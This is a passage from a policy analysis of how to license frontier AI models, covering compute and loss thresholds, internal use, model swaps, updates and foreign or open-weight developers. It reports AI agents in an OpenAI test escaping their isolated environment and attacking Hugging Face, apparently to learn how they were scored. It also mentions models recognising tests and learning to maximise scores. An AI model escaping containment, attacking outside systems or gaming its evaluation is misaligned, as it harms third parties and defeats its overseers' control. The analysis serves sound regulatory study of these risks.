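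The third technique, model expansion, enlarges a small trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20–76% less compute than training an equivalent model from scratch, a range so wide that it would be difficult to write into law. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, training from scratch would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the low end of the range and 2 × 10^26 at the high end. Whether the model needed a licence under a 10^26 FLOP threshold would depend on which saving the regulator assumed.

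The fourth is to use more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos report that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of compute usually makes up for training it with about 100 times less. In mathematics and coding, running it with 100,000 to a million times that amount makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore do work that would normally need one trained with 10^26.

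The developer or user pays this extra cost for every answer, so the technique suits a few valuable tasks better than a mass-market chatbot. Planning a single serious attack could be one of those tasks, so the cost doesn't improve security much. The authority also cannot count the compute that users will use after the developer applies for a licence. Testing the model with ample compute for each answer would be more practical. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues more broadly that the shift towards such methods undermines laws based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI.

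Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their savings estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. The estimates give reason to expect that a compute threshold will miss some models, but they are too rough to use as legal conversion rates.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan noted that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would have covered these models. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the models' training compute have usually been too high.

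On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said progress could speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving July's Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

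Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. The framework that Amodei presented covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot be sure because they keep their figures secret.

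The disclosure is stronger evidence against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^25. It shows that a frontier model can fall below 10^26, but gives no exact amounts from which to judge how long a 10^25 threshold would last. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029 and less than 10^25 in 2030. If algorithms improved faster, this would happen sooner.

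### The dispute over pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that accounts for improvements in algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, he argued that developers should agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He was proposing an industry standard, but legislators could use the same measure to decide which models need a licence.

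A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

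A loss threshold still applies to a model if a better algorithm lets the developer reach the same loss with half the compute. It also gives an early warning, since the developer can measure loss before starting reinforcement learning. But in his December reply, Kaplan raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

His first objection was that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

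| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could manipulate the loss. They could adjust their training methods so that it looked worse while the model remained just as capable, at almost no cost, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This would be an easier way to avoid the licence requirement than any of the compute-saving techniques, all of which take some engineering.

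The third objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. A model trained in a badly designed environment can learn to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train models.

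Anthropic's automated tests give the third objection some support. The misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But these models probably differ in more than the scale of their pretraining, and Kaplan warns that the trend is harder to interpret because models are getting better at recognising tests.

The two chief scientists disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Pachocki had conceded that loss misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and is difficult to compare between laboratories. He wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Kaplan also wants to track loss, together with capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His figures are a strong argument against using loss as the only trigger, but they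 don't rule out using it as one of several.

How much a loss trigger would add also depends on which stage of training progress comes from. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the improvement came from later stages of training. Loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A loss trigger would therefore have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 but picked up much of the progress in 2026.

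To use loss to decide which models need a licence, an authority would have to measure it on its own secret text. Otherwise, developers could choose text that made their models look weaker. The authority would also have to allow for different ways of dividing text into tokens, for example by averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens. This would make models easier to compare, but a developer could still deliberately make its model's loss worse.

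### What the remedies cost

The easiest fix is to count all training compute. Developers already plan their chip use, and a total leaves less to argue about than a rule that counts only some stages of training. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know how much compute the original developer used, but legislators could require that developer to pass the figure on. They would also need to decide whether to count compute used to generate training data with another model. If they left it out, distillation would remain a partial loophole. Even a perfect count would miss a model that a skilled developer trained with little compute.

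Lowering the threshold catches more of these models but adds to the authority's work. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to have crossed 10^25 FLOP and none was known to have crossed 10^26, according to the Epoch AI data that Pistillo and Villalobos used. The number above 10^25 is probably higher now, but nobody outside the laboratories can count exactly, and Kaplan's remark about overestimates suggests that some models on public lists may actually fall below the threshold.

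The authority's workload could grow quickly. If 40 models a year needed a review and each review took a team 30 days, the authority would need at least four teams working year-round. A size test like Anthropic's would reduce the number of reviews, but it would exempt a small company that distils a powerful model. It may be better to use a low threshold to require a notice and a short capability test, and to reserve the full review for models that do well on dangerous tasks.

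Capability tests come closest to measuring what a licensing authority cares about. They are also the remedy that takes the most work, since someone has to design them, keep them secret and replace them as models improve. Some of the most important abilities are hard to test from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research, one of the measures that Kaplan recommends. METR had extensive access, but both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government could demand that evidence, but it would struggle to publish a clear threshold that developers could plan around.

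Another option is to license the developer and cover all of its models above a low minimum. The company then has no reason to keep a training run just below a licensing threshold, and the authority can follow its work from one model to the next. But this also burdens harmless products from large companies, and a newcomer's first dangerous model can go unlicensed. A capability test for developers of any size could reduce the second problem.

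How a law combines its triggers may matter as much as which ones it uses. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could escape by staying below either one. Escaping would have been harder if exceeding one threshold had been enough, because a developer would have had to stay below both. Anthropic's proposal covers companies with high revenue or high spending, but only if their model also exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer of any size could therefore escape by training efficiently enough to stay below that threshold. Extending the compute test to models that perform as well as those above the threshold would close this route, though officials would need a reliable way to compare models.

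An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This standard would have kept up with better algorithms without further legislation, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it. The final version replaced the standard with fixed figures that a state agency would update from January 2027. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks as technology improves.

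If the threshold is to be revised regularly, legislators need to decide whether it should rise or fall. If they want to license every model with a particular dangerous ability, the compute threshold should fall as developers learn to produce that ability with less compute, and the authority will have more models to review each year. If they want to examine only the most advanced models, the threshold may need to rise as developers use more compute to train them. A law that only tells officials to keep the threshold "up to date" leaves this choice to the officials, and developers have an obvious interest in arguing for a higher threshold.

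## Covering internal use, swapped models and later changes

A trigger determines which models need a licence, but a law must also say when the developer must have one. Many proposals require the licence at public release, so a model can cause harm inside the company, or help build its successor, before the developer needs one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including one it had not released, could hack. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own with software tools. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment but escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). METR investigated in August and found that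 about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

A licence for public release would not have applied, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. A licence for internal use might not have prevented the break-in either, because it began in a test, and somebody has to test a model before an authority can judge whether it is safe to use. A condition on testing, such as proof that the test machines had no route to the internet, would have been more relevant.

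The companies responded with voluntary pauses. OpenAI committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also paused some training. It later resumed most of that training but kept some high-risk training environments closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring.

### Which rules would have covered it

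| Rule | Would it have applied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Not to the incident, according to the state | The incident fell below the reporting threshold |
| US executive order of 2 June (in force, voluntary) | No | It concerns access shortly before release |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Probably not | The model was still in development |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | No | Its review comes before release |
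| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Probably not | It leaves out structured tests and systems not offered to others |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Possibly | It covers internal use, but only above 10^26 FLOP and when a catastrophe is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Probably | Government evaluators would test models before internal use |

Among the laws in force, SB 53 comes closest to covering internal use. Large developers must send California a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state can therefore learn something about unreleased models, but it cannot block their use. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the Hugging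 Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting incidents.

One of two possible reasons is severity. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes reportable incidents as those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in. The Act also has a category for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it applies only if the deception happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

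The other possible reason is the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which McCandlish blamed. He is right that the law excludes models below the threshold. An official analysis by the California Assembly lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. But IT之家 reported that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training figures, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's model was below the threshold.

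Severity is therefore the better-supported explanation. If it is correct, lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made the break-in reportable. California would also have to count a loss of control as an incident even when nobody is hurt. Governor Newsom asked state agencies to consider this change in September. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed.

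General law still applies when AI rules do not. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks in November.

### What a developer gains before release

A developer also gets much of a model's value from internal use, before any release gate takes effect. In March 2026, before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about working with it. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

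Since August, Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work and taken part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In an October investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR found most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research.

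Requiring a license only for release could make this worse. If a review takes 90 days, the developer has the model to itself for 90 days longer and can use that time to work on the next one. By the time officials approve the first model, the company may be relying on a stronger one that they have never seen.

The scale of internal use matters for safety as well. Infobae reports that Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Its monitors blocked only about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, but the sample exceeded a billion, so they must have blocked more than 20,000. Most of those were probably minor, and the figure leaves out anything the monitors missed.

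### Ways to reach a model earlier

The earliest option is a licence for training. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator compares the developer's forecast of the model's abilities with test results from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). If the results fall outside an agreed range, the developer must revise its forecast, and if the new forecast is much higher, it must also tighten security. The regulator could halt training in extreme cases, for example if a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly. A bad forecast slows the project, which gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly.

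A training licence could also have set conditions for the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI. Its weakness is that officials must grant it before the model exists. They can inspect the security of the buildings and the plans for testing, but they can only forecast the model's abilities.

A less burdensome option is to require a risk assessment of internal use, which SB 53 already does in summary form. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that federal law require assessments of internal training and use as well as release, according to the Greek news site Infocom. He also proposed letting the government block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This goes further than Anthropic's June framework, which relied mainly on reports for internal use.

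Evaluators inside the company could check whether an assessment matches what its staff do. Amodei would give them the same kind of access as employees. A California report of 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that licensed outside organisations test models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could also order an immediate halt if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, though the developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

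The same report recommends letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could, for example, cap the computing power a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use for this, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The legislature must approve the recommendations before they take effect.

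### A waiting period before research use

Amodei's most unusual proposal would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, starting when it finishes training an advanced model. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes and less than half of the 30 days in the June executive order.

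The wait costs a developer less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *s* times as fast as the old one. A wait of *W* days then delays the next model by:

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

This assumes that the next model takes longer than *W* days to build. The table gives the delay for each length of wait.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
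|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The delay is longest when the new model is a large improvement, which is also when testing it first matters most. But slowing research is only part of the delay's purpose. If nobody tests the model during the wait, the developer will learn nothing more about its dangers.

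A legal version would need to define when the wait starts. Otherwise, a developer could use an unfinished checkpoint in its research, or keep training a little longer and never declare the model complete. Starting the wait at the first research use of any checkpoint above a set level of ability would prevent this. Legislators would also have to define research use, which is hard when AI takes part in over 90% of a company's research and development. In September, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company was still working out "if or how" its ideas on pacing could become policy language, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

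### Cost, secrecy and speed

Developers have more internal models than released ones, and they change them constantly. Requiring a licence for every checkpoint would soon overwhelm an authority. Some opponents of SB 53 objected even to independent audits, which are much less demanding than licensing, and legislators removed them from the bill. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by having the developer and regulator agree on tests during the months of training. It would also drop requirements that matter little when only trusted employees use a model, such as some on bias. An authority could go further and require a licence only when a company lets a capable model act on its own at scale or reach the open internet.

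Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the evidence that best shows how dangerous an internal model is may also help competitors copy it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including the company's internal tests of AI research ability. METR could ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions, but outside readers could not check the answers. California's law has a similar limit, since the legislature exempted the summaries on internal use from public-records requests. Regulators can see secret evidence without publishing it, but then the public has to trust the regulators.

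Evaluators also depend on companies for access. A METR employee, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep the laboratories willing to work with them. California's report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would not lose work for reporting unfavorable findings.

A developer that waits may lose ground to one that doesn't. After the July incidents, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a rival's better model. The risk of losing ground is a good argument against relying on voluntary waits, and it may explain why Anthropic's trial is so short. It is a weaker argument against a law that makes all the leading domestic developers wait equally, though such a law would not slow developers it doesn't cover.

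Some supporters of early control worry that the law will take effect too late. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that measures to delay recursive self-improvement must be in place within nine months. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would miss that deadline because of its 18-month delay. Wiblin's estimate depends on a disputed forecast, but a regulator could reduce the risk of acting too late by starting with duties that need little preparation, such as reporting internal use.

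### When the tested model is not the one in use

A licence based on tests depends on the developer using the model it submitted. Model substitution means submitting one model and running another, perhaps a stronger version or one with weaker safeguards. Covert deployment means using a model without telling the authority. Inspectors can examine a public service that runs a substituted model, but covert deployment may leave nothing visible outside the company.

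*Certified Safe* includes two measures that make substitution harder. During training, the regulator checks that the reported training run is genuine and matches the authorised scale, data and methods. The developer then hands over a final version of the model before the formal tests begin. Earlier checkpoint results would also help expose a swap, because a much worse performance in the final tests than at the last checkpoint would need an explanation.

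An authority can keep the submitted version as a sealed copy that nobody may alter. It can also compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one number in the model changes. An inspector who visits a data centre can compute the hash of the file running there and compare the two codes in seconds. The authority could hold only the hash and leave the sealed copy in a secure store at the company, so that there would be no second place from which thieves could steal the weights.

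A hash shows that two files differ but not whether the difference matters. Providers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but changes the answers only slightly. A developer can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights or their hash, by adding software tools, removing a filter or letting the model reason for longer. A version record therefore has to list these settings too, with the date, reason and approver for each change.

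Spot checks test whether the record is true. Inspectors can send the same questions to the sealed copy and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public service. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, inspectors must compare patterns across many answers. The accounts must also be hard to recognise, because a provider could send suspected inspectors to the approved model and other customers to a different one. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted.

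The number of checks depends on how widely the developer uses the substitute. If it handles a share *p* of requests, and each check reliably recognises it, the chance that *n* random checks catch it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a substitute model handles 5% of requests, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding it and 60 have a 95% chance. If the developer reserves it for a few chosen customers, random checks will almost certainly miss it. Inspectors would then have to search the company's customer records for accounts with unusual access and examine those.

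Inspectors need different evidence to detect covert deployment inside a company, because they have no public service to query. They can compare the version record with logs of what the company's computers were doing, and ask which model produced a particular piece of code or research. Anthropic can already say what share of its code Claude wrote, so a record linking work to a model version seems feasible. An evaluator with an employee's access might also notice an unrecorded model that staff use every day. A small project known to only a few people would be much harder to find.

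### When an update needs a new licence

Even an honest developer will soon be running a different version from the one officials tested. Requiring approval for every change would make users wait for harmless improvements and force developers to leave known security flaws open while officials study the repairs. But if no change needs approval, the licence for the first version covers every later one, however different.

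Existing laws and bills mostly use the size of a change to decide whether a modified model faces new requirements. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a new report before deploying a "substantially modified" frontier model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which was vetoed, would from 2027 have counted a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the extra training exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. Cost is easy to audit but is a poor measure of danger. Connecting a model to the open internet may cost almost nothing and change what it can do far more than expensive training to improve its prose.

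Another approach, used in aviation, is to add requirements for features that the standard rules do not cover. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls these "special conditions", and *Certified Safe* notes that the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. In the paper's AI example, a model found to be able to navigate the internet by itself has to meet an extra requirement, which is tested with a new experiment. The same could be done after release, so that the review focuses on what is new.

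An authority could sort changes along these lines:

| Change | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| Repair of a security flaw | Make it at once and notify the authority |
| Compression or similar engineering | Record it and repeat a short set of tests |
| Further training or more reasoning time | Test for dangerous abilities, with a full review if they have grown by a set amount |
| New tools or greater freedom to act | Review the new abilities before use |
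| Weaker safeguards, or a move from internal use to public release | Apply for a new licence |

A series of small changes could still escape review if officials compared each version only with the one before it, as happened with medical devices under the 510(k) procedure. For example, Kaplan gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three Claude Sonnet models on Anthropic's capability index. If a gain of eight points triggered a new review, neither step would have been large enough, although the total gain was ten. A developer could also stay under SB 1047's cost threshold by spending $4 million on each of three rounds of fine-tuning, unless the rule added the costs together.

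The remedy is to compare every version with the last one that went through a full review. SB 53 already counts compute cumulatively, since its 10^26 FLOP threshold includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Cumulative comparison is also a more reliable way to measure changes in ability. If a test score can vary by three points through chance, officials cannot tell whether a three-point gain is real, but a ten-point gain since the last full review is hard to dismiss as chance.

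A fixed expiry date would cover changes that no single measure detects, such as several new tools that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A licence might last a year, or end sooner if the model's abilities had grown by the set amount. The developer would then have to submit the whole system as customers were using it, including its tools and safeguards, and the authority would seal a new copy for later comparisons.

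## Reaching developers abroad and open-weight models

Version records and repeat reviews work only if the authority has some power over the developer. A foreign developer may have no staff, servers or customers in the country, and opponents of licensing often argue that strict rules would push domestic developers abroad. "Relocation" can mean moving the company to another country, moving only its training or hosting, or withholding a product from the regulated market.

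### What companies have done

Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, warning that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. SB 53, a lighter law, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. But SB 53 doesn't make developers wait for approval, so this is weak evidence that they would stay if they needed a licence.

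The pattern in Europe was similar. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 threat by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin later that year and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British industry group, in which 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. The survey measured intentions, and founders might want to move for reasons other than regulation, such as easier access to capital.

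Training is easier to move, because a company can rent a data centre abroad without moving its staff. The clearest evidence is that Chinese firms responded to US restrictions on chip exports partly by finding cloud workarounds, according to Abiri. In March 2025 Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but its concern was energy supply, not safety rules.

Copyright could also affect where companies train. The AI Act requires providers to respect EU copyright law, but according to Yew and colleagues, whether that law covers training outside the EU is an open question.

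A company cannot always avoid a law by moving its servers. When Google was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that the conduct had taken place on remote cloud servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

Withholding a product is the best-documented response to regulation. Google left the EU out when it widened access to its Bard chatbot in May 2023, then launched there in July after discussions with the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 3.2 denied EU companies the right to use those models directly, though anyone with a copy of the weights could still run them.

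Whether a developer defeats a country's licensing law by withholding a model there depends on where the harm would come from. If the law is meant to protect local users from a bad product, keeping the product out also protects them. If the worry is cyberattacks, criminals abroad can still use the model against targets in the country, and the authority will not have tested it.

### Licensing the sale

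The main answer to developers relocating is a condition of sale, like the one Hassabis proposed, that applies wherever the developer is based. Senator Scott Wiener made this argument in reply to OpenAI in 2024. His bill, SB 1047, covered companies doing business in California, so a developer that moved to Texas would have escaped it only by also giving up its Californian customers.

The AI Act likewise covers providers that put an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can also cover a system that runs entirely abroad if people in the EU use its output. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, which gives regulators someone to contact.

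How well licensing reaches developers abroad depends on what the market is worth to them. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $1 billion a year in a country where the licence fee is $50 million a year and licensing delays sales of its main model by 60 days. Even if the developer loses all its profit for those 60 days, the fee and the delay together cost it about $214 million, so it should stay. A developer making $40 million a year should leave. In the first case the delay costs more than three times as much as the fee, so a faster review would do more to keep large developers than a lower fee.

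A developer may also try to keep earning revenue in a market while distancing its AI from it. Yew and colleagues describe a company that runs its models outside the EU, where its staff use the output to make decisions affecting people in the EU. The company could argue that only a human decision had reached the EU. Ordinary software might take the place of the staff. For example, an AI system abroad could label the speech, images and sounds in a video, and a simple rule-based program could combine these labels into a single tag that EU users can search.

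These arguments might fail in court, because the Act's preamble says the rule on output is meant to prevent circumvention. But a similar gap could matter for frontier models. A security consultancy outside the EU could use an unlicensed model to find flaws in a German company's software, then send the company a report written by the consultancy's staff. The company would benefit from the model even though nobody had sold it in the EU. Legislators could extend the licence requirement to services that rely heavily on a model, but officials would struggle to prove which model a foreign consultant had used. This way around licensing is practical for expensive expert work, but much less so for a chatbot with millions of users.

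### Would strict rules drive developers away?

OpenAI has made two arguments about this that are easy to confuse. One is a warning that AI development will move abroad. In an April 2025 submission to the British government on copyright, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI said that companies choose where to train partly based on regulation, that investment will flow to places that encourage AI development, and that "talent will concentrate where AI development and model training take place".

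The other argument is that foreign developers benefit when laws are harder to enforce against them, even if no developer moves. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI (2025) said that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws, because states can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Abiri presents this passage as a prediction that development will move to places with little oversight, but it is about unequal enforcement.

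Abiri replies that China also regulates AI, although such warnings imply that it is an unregulated rival. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and the search company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Chinese analysts worried that the rules might slow domestic firms more than Western ones.

Baidu unveiled its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August. The new rules took effect only on 15 August, so nearly all of the wait came before they were in force. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly received approval. The lack of a settled process may have contributed as much to the delay as the review itself.

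Abiri also reports that the final Chinese rules dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. China's filing system exempts services that providers don't offer to the mainland public. The evidence therefore supports Abiri's claim that China regulates AI, but it doesn't address OpenAI's complaint that an American state cannot easily enforce its own law against a Chinese developer.

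Evidence from other industries supports Abiri on a different point, how long review takes. A 1992 reform let the FDA charge companies fees, and its median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before the reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. A well-funded authority with fixed deadlines can therefore be much faster than a poorly funded one. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictions on labour and immigration. If she is right, removing a licensing requirement would not be enough to attract many developers, though it could influence a company choosing between two otherwise similar places.

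So far, there is clearer evidence that governments change AI laws for fear of losing developers than that such laws drive developers away. Britain delayed a planned AI bill partly because ministers worried about scaring off investment, according to Abiri. No country has yet imposed a demanding licence on frontier models, so the prediction that developers would leave is untested.

One of Abiri's arguments also weakens the case for national licensing. On a popular public chatbot ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri concludes that a country gains little by giving up safety for such a short lead. But if rivals catch up that quickly, a country gains little time by keeping a dangerous model off its market.

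### Models with no local seller

A licensing requirement that applies only to sales does not cover models that are given away. Moonshot can publish a model's weights from Beijing, and somebody in Paris can download them without paying or signing anything. The AI Act does cover such a release on paper, because its exemption for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk. But a regulator may be unable to collect a fine from a developer with no business in the EU, and it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

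A government has more power over companies that run open-weight models for others. Few people can run the largest models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reported in September 2026, drawing on a Mozilla study, that the files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. On a common index of AI ability, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below.

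Most users therefore reach large open-weight models through a hosting company. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, says in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* that "no one is running these models on their devices". A licensing law could forbid domestic hosts and marketplaces from offering unlicensed models, which would cover a lot of ordinary use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those. A criminal group could still use a foreign host or run the models on rented chips.

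Such a rule would also take cheap models away from companies that use them harmlessly. A host could limit this loss by applying for a licence itself and submitting the model with its own safeguards. The authority would then be approving that hosted service, not the weights, which anyone else could still run without the safeguards.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The engineer Sebastian Raschka has measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones by finding, for each open-weight model, the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis, reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The 64-day figure is more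 useful to a licensing authority because it is how long people had to wait for an open-weight equivalent of Claude Fable 5.1.

Other estimates are longer:

- Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete.
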